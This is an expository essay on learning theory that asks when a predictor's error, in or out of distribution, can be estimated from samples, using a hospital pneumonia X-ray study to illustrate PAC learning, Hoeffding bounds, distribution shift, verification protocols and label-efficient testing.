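# Can a learner's out-of-distribution error be estimated from samples? Estimability and learnability in PAC-style theory

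## What separates learning well from knowing how well one has learned?

In machine learning, a learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples with known answers and returns a rule for predicting the answers to new cases. Most of the mathematical theory of such algorithms concerns when the rule will be accurate. A separate body of theory concerns when anyone can tell, from finite data, how accurate the rule is. Even in simple settings, one of these problems can be solvable when the other is not. The difference between them grows when the new cases differ in kind from the old ones, as when one hospital adopts a diagnostic program that another hospital developed.

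In one such case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers) to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network for testing. Their main score was the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from NIH.

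Nobody could have inferred the 0.717 from the 0.802. The Mount Sinai test was sound, since it used patients whose images were not in the training set, but it measured performance only at Mount Sinai. A higher score on the training distribution also need not mean a higher score elsewhere. Zech and colleagues built training sets that mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5 per cent at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same mixture and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the score on the mixture rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The network had probably learned to recognise the hospital, which strongly predicted the diagnosis in that mixture but didn't help in Indiana.

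No standard correction can turn a model's score on internal data into an estimate of its score on outside data, because the difference varies. In the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), all six models did somewhat worse on outside data. But in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025), a study of two Boston hospitals, a model from Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Mass General as in the study's internal tests, while a model transferred in the opposite direction did significantly worse.

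### Distributions, hypotheses and error

The theory represents a hospital as a *distribution* $D$, which is fixed but unknown and generates random pairs $(x, y)$, here an X-ray and a label for whether pneumonia is present. A *sample* is a list of pairs drawn independently from one distribution. Training data come from the *source distribution* (Mount Sinai, say). The *target distribution* is the one on which we want to know the error, and it may be the same as the source or a different one, like NIH.

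A *hypothesis* is a function from inputs to labels, and a *hypothesis class* is a set of hypotheses from which an algorithm may choose. For example, all the networks of one architecture form a class. If each X-ray comes with a single opacity score, the rules "report pneumonia when the score is at least $t$", one for each threshold $t$, form a much smaller class.

A *loss* puts a number on a single prediction. The zero–one loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average over fresh draws is the *population error*, the probability of a mistake on a new case:

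$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

The subscript matters. Positive images made up 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai data and 1.2 per cent of the NIH data, so the useless rule that never reports pneumonia has an error of 0.342 at the first hospital and 0.012 at the second. (AUC is immune to this trick, because it depends on rankings alone. To turn rankings into diagnoses, Zech and colleagues chose a new cut-off on each test set so as to catch 95 per cent of the positive images, and that step already uses labels from the target.)

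Leslie Valiant's 1984 notion of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning gives success an exact meaning. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, sets it out for two cases. Call a distribution *realizable* by a class when some hypothesis in the class has zero error on it. An algorithm $A$ PAC-learns the class if, for every error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ such that, on every realizable distribution and with at least that many examples in the sample $S$,

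$$\Pr\,[\,L_D(A(S)) > \varepsilon\,] < \delta.$$

The required sample size may not depend on the distribution, since nobody knows the distribution.

The threshold rules illustrate this. Suppose a perfect threshold exists, and the algorithm returns the lowest score among the positive training examples. It then errs only on scores between the true threshold and its own. Its error can exceed 5 per cent only if all the training examples fall outside a band just above the true threshold that carries 5 per cent of the probability. With 59 examples, the chance of that is at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.0485, so 59 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, whatever the distribution of scores.

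*Agnostic* PAC learning drops the perfect hypothesis. The algorithm now faces every distribution whatsoever, and it has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that the class allows:

$$\Pr\,\Big[\,L_D(A(S)) > \inf_{h \in H} L_D(h) + \varepsilon\,\Big] < \delta.$$

If the best threshold misdiagnoses 12 per cent of patients, an agnostic learner with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ succeeds by misdiagnosing no more than 15 per cent. The guarantee only limits how much worse the learner does than the best rule in the class. An evaluator who doesn't know the 12 per cent figure therefore can't work out the learner's error from the guarantee, even when the learner has learned well.

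The amount of data needed for learning depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for each possible way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single score either way, but given two scores they cannot mark the lower one positive and the higher one negative. Rules that report pneumonia when the score lies inside some interval have VC dimension 2, because they can label two scores in every possible way, but given three scores they cannot mark the outer two positive and the middle one negative. The class of all possible labellings of a thousand images has VC dimension 1,000, and in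 that class the labels of 500 images place no constraint on the labels of the other 500.

### What an estimator has to deliver

The evaluator holds some data $Z$ and wants one number, the population error $L$ of a predictor. An *estimator* $E$ is a function that turns $Z$, and sometimes a description of the learning algorithm as well, into a guess at $L$. It works with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$ over a collection of distributions if, for every distribution in the collection,

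$$\Pr\,[\,|E(Z) - L| < \varepsilon\,] \geq 1-\delta.$$

When source and target differ, each member of the collection is a pair of distributions. The error is *estimable* over the collection if some estimator meets this standard. The term comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), whose exact definitions also fix the size of the training sample.

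Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, use the term "estimatable" and extend the idea to the probability of any event that a sample determines, such as the set of X-rays that a trained network gets wrong or the set of species missing from a naturalist's catch. They also require a small mean squared error, whereas Gastpar and colleagues require a small chance of a large miss. The first condition implies the second. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 leaves at most a 4 per cent chance of missing by 0.05 or more.

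Changing any one part of the definition can turn an easy problem into an impossible one, or the reverse. For example, if the collection of distributions has a single member, the estimator can ignore the data and return the right number. If the algorithm's error is below 0.05 on every member, the estimator can always answer 0.025 and be within 0.025 of the truth. Estimation becomes hard when an algorithm does well on some members and badly on others, while the evaluator's data look much the same in both cases. Gastpar and colleagues therefore study settings where no algorithm learns the whole collection at the given sample size, which they call *overparameterized*.

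The tolerance also needs a benchmark. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 achieves a tolerance of one half without using any samples, because the true error lies between 0 and 1.

What the evaluator knows about the algorithm can matter as much as the data. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its training sample and always returns the same hypothesis $h_0$. An evaluator who knows this can treat the training examples as a fresh test, since they had no influence on $h_0$, and the share of them that $h_0$ gets wrong is a good estimate of its error. Now take away that knowledge and leave only the sample and the hypothesis. If $h_0$ fits all the examples, it may be a lucky constant, or it may be the product of a search through a vast class for something that fits these very examples, in which case the fit is weak evidence. (The same algorithm also shows that one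 can know without learning: its error is easy to estimate and may be terrible.)

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, study an evaluator somewhere in between, who may run the training procedure as often as desired, on real or invented data, but may not read its code. Their paper also separates two targets that people often confuse. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model that algorithm $A$ produces from $n$ examples. The error of that one model is $L_D(\hat f_n)$. The expected error of the algorithm is the average

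$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,L_D(\hat f_n)\,]$$

over all the training samples that it might have received. A researcher who writes that logistic regression performs well on some problem is making a claim about the average, and then usually supports it with a test of one fitted model. The hospital that is about to install a program cares about the program. Somebody who proposes a new training method cares about the average. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, keep the same distinction when source and target differ: the risk of a hypothesis is an average over target cases, and the error of a learner is a further average of that risk over training sets from the source.

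An algorithm's expected error over training samples can be harder to estimate than the error of the model it returns from a given sample, even though the expected error is a fixed number and the model's error varies with the sample. An example from Feldman and colleagues, adapted here to classifiers, shows this. An algorithm returns a perfect classifier unless one particular rare case appears in the training sample, in which case it returns a classifier that is always wrong. Anyone who looks at the sample knows whether the resulting model's error is 0 or 1. The expected error is the probability that the rare case appears in the sample. This is 0 if the case never occurs, and about 0.39 if it makes up one in 200 of the population and the sample has 100 examples. Yet in the second situation about 61% of samples do not contain the rare case, and these look just like samples from the first, so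 they cannot be used to tell which expected error is correct.

Randomness in training, such as a network's random starting values, adds another choice about which error to estimate. Gastpar and colleagues average the error over the algorithm's internal randomness, whereas Feldman and colleagues give the estimator the random seed and aim to estimate the error of the one predictor that training produced.

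A *certificate* is weaker than an estimate. It is an upper bound on the true error that holds with probability $1-\delta$, and it may be much larger than the error itself. The number 1 is a valid certificate for every predictor. In the threshold example, 59 examples certify an error of at most 0.05 before any testing, whether the actual error is 0.04 or 0.0004. That may be enough for a hospital that only wants to stay below some danger level. But certificates of 0.30 and 0.35 don't help a hospital choose between two programs, because either program may be the better one. As Gastpar and colleagues observe, a bound that stayed close to the true error on every distribution would amount to an estimator, so proofs that the error cannot be estimated also limit how tight such bounds can be.

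### Too few samples, or the wrong kind

The Mount Sinai network scored 0.756 on the Indiana X-rays, compared with 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own. But only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images were positive, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Indiana score ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so the difference may be due to chance. More labelled images from Indiana would show whether it is.

Suppose instead that Indiana had sent ten million images and no labels. The evaluator could learn the distribution of Indiana's X-rays to any precision and still not know how often the network's diagnoses were right. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) draws the same distinction, between statistical imprecision and problems of *identification*, "the inferential difficulties that persist when sample size grows without bound". The target error is *identifiable*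 if perfect knowledge of the distributions that the evaluator can observe would leave only one possible value for it. If it would leave several values that are far apart, no estimator can be accurate for all of them.

Identification can also fail only partly, when the data limit the error to a range without determining it. Manski's field, partial identification, studies how wide that range is. Suppose a program reports pneumonia in 30 per cent of a hospital's X-rays, and the hospital knows from its records that 34.2 per cent are positive, but not which ones. If every reported case is a true one, the error is 4.2 per cent. If none is, the error is 64.2 per cent. More unlabelled images do not narrow that range. At a hospital where 1.2 per cent are positive and the program reports 2 per cent, the range is only 0.8 to 3.2 per cent, which is useful to the evaluator even though it isn't a unique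 answer.

### How the target may differ from the source

Without target labels, an evaluator has to get identification from assumptions about the shift. Write $p_S$ and $p_T$ for probabilities under source and target.

- Under *covariate shift*, inputs change in frequency but each input keeps its label probabilities: $p_T(y \mid x) = p_S(y \mid x)$. A hospital might see older patients, while an image of a given appearance means the same thing in both places. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, add the condition that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source.
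- Under *label shift*, classes change in frequency but each class keeps its appearance: $p_T(x \mid y) = p_S(x \mid y)$. In an epidemic more people have the disease, and those who have it look on film as patients always did.
- Under *unrestricted shift*, the label probabilities for each input may change in any way. Even perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs then fails to fix the error, as Garg and colleagues prove.

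The choice between the first two assumptions matters. In one example, half the patients at a source hospital have pneumonia, and a program reports pneumonia whenever it finds a shadow on the lung. Shadows appear in 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 30 per cent of those without it, so 60 per cent of all images have a shadow and the program errs on 20 per cent of patients. At the target hospital, only 36 per cent of images have a shadow, and none are labelled.

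Under covariate shift, one in four shadows is still a false alarm (15 of every 60), and one in eight clear images still comes from a patient with pneumonia (5 of every 40). The target error is $0.36 \times 0.25 + 0.64 \times 0.125 = 0.17$. Under label shift, the share $q$ of sick patients must satisfy $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.36$, which gives $q = 0.1$. The program misses a tenth of the sick patients and raises false alarms for 30 per cent of the rest, so its error is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.28$. The evaluator has the same data in both cases, but the error is below the source hospital's 20 per cent under covariate shift and well above it under label shift. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two bell curves.

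The real pneumonia data appear to fit neither assumption. The disease was far more common at Mount Sinai, as label shift would allow, but the images within a class probably differed too, since most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines and from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiology reports also used a looser standard than the other two sites, counting an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The same image could therefore have received different labels at different sites, which violates the covariate shift assumption. The extra condition about possible inputs looks doubtful too, because a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH.

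### What the evaluator may hold

With labelled target samples, the evaluator can count mistakes. Gastpar and colleagues distinguish this from proving a bound, because it measures one result after the fact and gives little insight into why the algorithm did well or badly. Labelling also takes money and expert time, and a hospital still deciding whether to buy may have no labels yet.

The buyer may also be given a finished program that accepts any image and returns a diagnosis, but whose training data are secret. The evaluator can then choose the tests, which is an advantage over random draws, but must draw conclusions about conditions that no test covered. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats this as inference about a whole family of tasks from a strict subset of the possible tests.

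| What the evaluator holds | In the hospital case | The question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled samples from the target | NIH X-rays with diagnoses | How many labels does an estimate of a given tolerance take? |
| The training sample only, with the target equal to the source | The Mount Sinai images that produced the network | Can the data that shaped a predictor also reveal its error? |
| Labelled source samples and unlabelled target inputs | Mount Sinai X-rays with diagnoses, NIH X-rays without | Which assumptions about the shift fix the target error, and how many samples does an estimate then need? |
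| Query access to a fixed model | A vendor's program that diagnoses any image the buyer submits | When can finitely many tests support a claim about conditions that nobody tested? |

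## How many labelled samples from the new distribution does an estimate take?

If a hospital can get diagnoses for a random sample of its own X-rays, it can estimate a program's error rate on its patients by running the program on the sample and counting the mistakes. It doesn't need to know how its patients differ from those in the training data. The number of diagnoses needed depends on the precision and confidence the hospital wants, and the same number is enough for any program.

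### A model fixed before testing

Let $h$ be a finished program with target error $L$. The evaluator draws $n$ labelled cases independently from the target distribution and records the share $\hat L$ that $h$ gets wrong. Each case is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $L$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often the share strays far from $L$:

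$$\Pr\,[\,|\hat L - L| \geq \varepsilon\,] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove it, write $X$ for the zero–one loss on one case. Because $X$ lies between 0 and 1, the mean of $e^{s(X-L)}$ is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for every $s > 0$. The $n$ cases are independent, so their means multiply, and the mean of $e^{sn(\hat L-L)}$ is at most $e^{ns^2/8}$. A positive quantity exceeds $a > 0$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$, so $\hat L$ overshoots $L$ by $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{ns^2/8 - sn\varepsilon}$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ turns this into $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for undershooting, so the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

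Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the sample size:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $3.689/0.005$, or 738 labels. Tightening the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, while cutting the failure probability $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it only to 1,521. The formula somewhat overestimates the number needed. By the usual normal approximation, about 385 labels are enough when the error is near one half, and fewer when it is smaller. But the $1/\varepsilon^2$ growth is unavoidable in general, because distinguishing a coin that lands heads 45 per cent of the time from one that does so 55 per cent of the time takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses.

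The source distribution, the hypothesis class and the training procedure do not appear in the formula. As Wu and colleagues point out, this kind of test relies only on independent sampling and needs no assumption about the model (it also covers only the one distribution that supplied the cases). A network with a billion parameters takes the same 738 labels as a threshold rule. Learning is different. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, give the sample size for agnostic learning of a class with VC dimension $d$ as

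$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to a constant factor. For $d = 1{,}000$ and the same tolerances, that is about 400,000 before the constant. Since $d$ can be as large as one likes, there is no limit to how much cheaper it can be to measure a model's error than to learn a good model.

Only labels relevant to the error being estimated count, though. Indiana's 3,807 labelled X-rays are enough to estimate a program's overall error to within 2.2 percentage points, by the same formula. But only 39 of them show pneumonia, so the share of pneumonia cases the program misses can be estimated only to within 22 points. Estimating that share to within 5 points would take 738 positive images, which means labelling about 72,000 X-rays at Indiana's rate of one positive in 98.

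### Errors too rare to count

A tolerance of five points is no use for failures that should almost never happen. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ tests without failing is $(1-p)^n$, and this equals 0.05 when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, which is 1 per cent for 300 tests and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. (The 59 examples for the threshold rules came from the same calculation, since 3/59 is about 0.05.) A one-sided Hoeffding bound would need about 15,000 tests to reach 1 per cent, because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as the tosses of a fair coin, and rare failures vary far less.

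This certifies an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't estimate the rate itself. The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate is below $3/n$ with 95 per cent probability. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. If the developer repairs the program after a failure, the count has to start again on new cases.

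### When the test set helps to choose the model

Both calculations assume that the test labels did not influence the program. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 programs that guess at random, each with a true error of 0.5, on the same 100 X-rays and keeps the best. There is a 59 per cent chance that at least one program gets 66 or more right.

If the developer fixes the list of programs in advance, estimating all their errors takes few additional labels. The chance that any of $k$ estimates misses by $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times the chance for one, so $\ln(2k/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ labels are enough for all $k$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is 1,659 labels for 100 programs and 3,501 for a million.

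But developers usually build each new program in response to earlier scores, so the list of programs depends on the test labels. For instance, a developer could keep the random guessers that got more than half the X-rays right and let them vote. The vote would get most of the old X-rays right but do no better than chance on new ones. According to Ngo and Kim (2026) in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, answering $k$ questions from one sample at a fixed precision takes on the order of $\log k$ examples if the analyst chooses all the questions beforehand, and roughly $\sqrt{k}$ if each question may depend on earlier answers. Even $\sqrt{k}$ requires special methods, such as adding noise to the answers so that they reveal little about any single case, and no method can do much better.

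With enough candidates, the test set may hold no usable information about the chosen program's error. Feldman and colleagues prove this with a construction, restated here for diagnostic programs. Suppose a developer has 10 test labels and 1,025 programs, one of which is always right while the others guess at random. With probability about 0.37, exactly one guesser also gets all 10 right. The developer picks one of the two perfect scorers, whose true accuracy is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, and the sample can't show which. The best estimate, 0.75, is off by 0.25 either way. The construction needs about twice as many programs for each extra label, so it doesn't contradict the logarithmic formula. Ten fresh labels would almost always show which program was picked, which is why careful developers keep a final test set unused until they have chosen. Training data influence a model far more than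 a test set used only to choose between programs, so estimating the model's error from them is harder.

### How good could any model in the class be?

Suppose a test shows that a program errs on 15 per cent of a hospital's patients. Retraining on local data is hardly worthwhile if the best rule of the same kind would err on 14 per cent, but it may be very worthwhile if that rule would err on only 3 per cent. To find out, the evaluator has to estimate $\inf_{h \in H} L_D(h)$, the lowest error achievable in the class $H$. One way is to learn a nearly optimal rule and test it, but that takes as many labels as learning does.

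For linear prediction, an estimate sometimes takes far fewer labelled samples. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, consider inputs $x$ with $d$ numerical features and a numerical label $y$, such as a severity score, under squared loss. In their basic model, the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, and a bound on fourth moments limits how common extreme values are. The label has variance 1 and equals $\beta \cdot x$ plus independent noise, with unknown weights $\beta$ and unknown noise variance $\sigma^2$. No linear rule can have a squared error below $\sigma^2$, so the goal is to estimate $\sigma^2$.

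Learning $\beta$ takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, even if there is no noise at all. Estimating $\sigma^2$ takes only about $\sqrt{d}$. The reason is that $yx$ has mean $\beta$, so for two independent examples the product $y_1 y_2\,(x_1 \cdot x_2)$ has mean $\beta \cdot \beta$, which is exactly the part of the label's variance that a linear rule can explain. Kong and Valiant average this product over all pairs and subtract the result from the label's variance:

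$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} y_i y_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j).$$

Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$. The obvious estimate of $\beta$, the average of the $y_i x_i$, has a squared error of about 1/2,000 in each coordinate. Over 10,000 coordinates these errors add up to 5, while the squared length of $\beta$ is at most 1, so the estimate is mostly noise. The average over pairs never multiplies an example by itself, which removes this accumulated noise. The remaining random error largely cancels over the two million pairs. If the labels are pure noise, the standard error of the pair average is about 0.07. In general, with probability $1-\delta$, the estimator is within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{d+n}/(\delta n)$ of the true value. No method can work with far fewer examples, because with fewer than some constant times $\sqrt{d}$, none can reliably tell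 labels that are pure noise from labels with almost no noise.

Even if the labels depend on the inputs in an arbitrary way, the same estimator approximates the squared error of the best linear rule, at the same rate and with a similar condition on extreme values. The evaluator must know how the features vary together. Learning this from unlabelled inputs takes at least on the order of $d$ of them. Without that knowledge, and with independent noise, the number of labelled examples needed rises to about $d^{\,1-1/\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ if no direction in the input space has a variance far smaller than the others, and to $d^{\,1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ if some do. Both rates are optimal. If the variances and weights may take any size, estimation takes on the order of $d$ examples, as many as learning, because the signal may lie in directions along which the inputs hardly vary.

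For yes-or-no labels, Kong and Valiant's guarantee is narrower. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the probability of a positive label is a logistic function of $\beta \cdot x$, which makes the two classes equally common. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a hospital where 1 per cent of the X-rays are positive. In their experiments on artificial data with up to 50,000 features, the estimator recovered the noise level from fewer examples than features. It also gave promising results when they predicted wine scores from tasting notes, after they used a large unlabelled collection to even out the variances.

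### Checking a claim that a model is nearly the best

A hospital may also get help from a company that has far more data but that it doesn't trust. Goldwasser and colleagues call the company the *prover* and the hospital the *verifier*, and define *PAC verification* by two conditions. If the prover follows the protocol, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the verifier gets a hypothesis whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. However the prover cheats, the verifier accepts a worse hypothesis with probability at most $\delta$.

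The verifier can measure the error of the proposed hypothesis with 738 labels. Showing that no other hypothesis does much better is harder, and here the prover can help. Suppose each hypothesis predicts pneumonia when a patient's opacity score reaches some threshold. Suppose also that 10 per cent of patients have pneumonia and a score below 0.6, while another 10 per cent have no pneumonia and a score of 0.6 or more. A threshold of 0.6 misclassifies exactly these patients, so its error is 20 per cent. A higher threshold still misses everyone in the first group, and a lower one still raises a false alarm for everyone in the second. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 10 per cent, so the error at 0.6 is at most twice the lowest achievable. The prover only has to send the number 0.6, and the verifier can check the two percentages on a small sample of its own.

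Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of $d$ separate thresholds, each for its own range of inputs. The prover sends $d$ such claims. Checking them one by one would take about $d$ samples, but the verifier can check them together with an identity test, which determines whether samples come from a stated distribution without estimating that distribution. This takes about $\sqrt{d}$ samples. Learning takes about $d$, even when the learner only has to get within a factor of two of the best error, and so does estimating the best error without a prover. So the savings that Kong and Valiant get without a prover depend on their assumptions about the inputs.

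A prover doesn't always save samples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct another class for which verification needs about as many samples as learning. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that for every class the verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so the saving is at most quadratic in $d$. Their proof uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The verifier has to distinguish purely random labels, on which every hypothesis has error one half, from slightly biased labels, on which some hypothesis has error lower by $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, whatever the prover sends. For rules that answer "yes" on a union of $d$ intervals, Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol that needs only about $\sqrt{d}$ samples and gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best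 error, without the factor of two.

In these protocols, the prover and verifier work with the same distribution. Ngo and Kim drop that requirement for algorithms that learn by querying averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The developer publishes the model with all the answers the algorithm received during training, and a hospital checks them against its own patients. The published answers already determine every query, so the hospital's data can't influence the queries. The hospital therefore needs only about $\log k$ samples to check $k$ answers, where the developer needed $\sqrt{k}$ to produce them. If the answers hold at the hospital too, the model meets the algorithm's goal there, wherever the training data came from. If they don't, the hospital rejects the model, even though it might have worked there.

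Two rival provers can reduce the number of labels further. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), a verifier chooses between two models with the help of two provers, at least one of them honest. The verifier sends both provers the same randomly drawn inputs and asks for the correct labels and the models' outputs. If their replies differ, it checks one disputed item and trusts the prover that was right about it for the rest. It therefore needs at most one label of its own, but has no protection if both provers lie in the same way.

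### Getting more from each label

Without a prover, an evaluator who has plenty of unlabelled inputs from the target can still save labels by choosing which inputs to label, which is called *active testing*. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts where the tested model is likely to fail, and the evaluator labels more of those inputs. To correct for the uneven selection, the evaluator weights each labelled input by $1/(Nq)$, where $N$ is the pool size and $q$ is the input's probability of selection. The standard estimator, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), adjusts these weights because labelled inputs leave the pool. The estimate is right on average with any surrogate, as long as every input has some chance of selection, but a bad surrogate can make it less precise than random sampling would.

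Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used this method to test Meta's Llama 2 models on four text-classification datasets. The estimation error was typically 32 per cent lower than with random sampling. The method did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. An input that the surrogate predicts to be easy is unlikely to be selected and so gets a large weight if it is, so one wrong label on such an input can distort the whole estimate.

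Large weights also cause trouble when the surrogate and the tested model find different inputs hard. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that LURE did no better than random sampling on questions that models answer in free text. The paper's own method has a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorts the questions into groups by how much those answers differ, and takes more labels from the groups where the outcome is less certain. Suppose a program errs on 40 per cent of a suspicious tenth of the X-rays and on 1 per cent of the rest. With 500 labels, the best split is 177 for the suspicious tenth and 323 for the others, and random sampling would need about 1,200 labels for the same precision. Real savings are smaller, because nobody knows the groups' error rates in advance. On language and image benchmarks,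 with models that included GPT-5.4, the method saved 22.9 per cent of the labels on average.

*Prediction-powered inference* leaves the choice of inputs to chance and gets its savings from cheap guesses at the missing labels. Let $Z$ be 1 if the program errs on a case and 0 if not, and let $g$ be another model's guess at $Z$. With $n$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled cases, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

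$$\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z - \lambda g),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the guesses get. Suppose the other model puts the program's error at 8 per cent on 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 500 labelled ones it guesses 8.2 per cent, and the true share is 11 per cent. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $8 + (11 - 8.2) = 10.8$ per cent. For any $\lambda$ chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the guesses are biased, because the labelled cases measure the bias. This requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution.

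The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between $Z$ and $g$. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels and a correlation of 0.8 saves 64 per cent. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine such guesses with LURE in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. On two image-classification datasets, LURE alone did worse than random sampling, and the combination generally did better than both. They also warn that a badly chosen $\lambda$ can make the estimate worse. If the guesses vary about as much as the true losses, $\lambda = 1$ helps only when the correlation is above one half. A second model that agreed well with radiologists at Mount Sinai might have a correlation below one half at Indiana, and with $\lambda = 1$ the hospital would then get a less precise estimate than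 by counting mistakes.

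## Can the training sample alone reveal a learner's error?

Suppose a hospital trains a program on 500 diagnosed X-rays. The program then gets all 500 right, so its *training error*, the share of mistakes on those X-rays, is zero. An evaluator wants to know how often the program will be wrong on new patients from the same distribution, but has only the labels used in training. The zero training error could mean that the program is good, or only that training searched until it found a program that fits those 500 X-rays.

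### When the training error is a good estimate

If training can return only one of $k$ hypotheses fixed in advance, the training sample can test them all, like the $k$ programs in the previous section. A sample large enough to estimate all $k$ errors at once also estimates the error of whichever hypothesis training picks, regardless of how it picks.

An infinite class needs a different count. There are infinitely many threshold rules, but they can label $n$ different scores in only $n+1$ ways. More generally, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n \geq d$ inputs in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, which for large $n$ is a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ conceivable labellings. Counting labellings instead of hypotheses leads to a property called *uniform convergence*. Write $L_S(h)$ for the share of the sample $S$ that $h$ gets wrong. A class $H$ has the property if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,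 there is a sample size beyond which, on every distribution,

$$\Pr\,\Big[\,\sup_{h \in H} |L_S(h) - L_D(h)| > \varepsilon\,\Big] \leq \delta.$$

When the inputs may follow any distribution, a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when it has uniform convergence, meaning that with enough samples every rule's training error is close to its true error. This holds exactly when the class's VC dimension is finite. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) starts from this classical equivalence. In one direction, if every rule's training error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true error, then the rule with the lowest training error has a true error within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. In the other direction, if the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size $n$ there are $2n$ inputs that the class can label in every possible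 way. A learner that has seen $n$ of them can only guess at the rest, and will be wrong on about a quarter of all $2n$.

So for a learnable class, a large enough training sample reveals the error of every hypothesis in the class. The sample must be on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$, and 500 X-rays are far too few for a class of VC dimension 1,000. Training samples are usually too small for large neural networks as well. Gastpar and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the VC dimension of a network with at least three layers grows in proportion to its number of connections.

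### Learning without estimating every hypothesis

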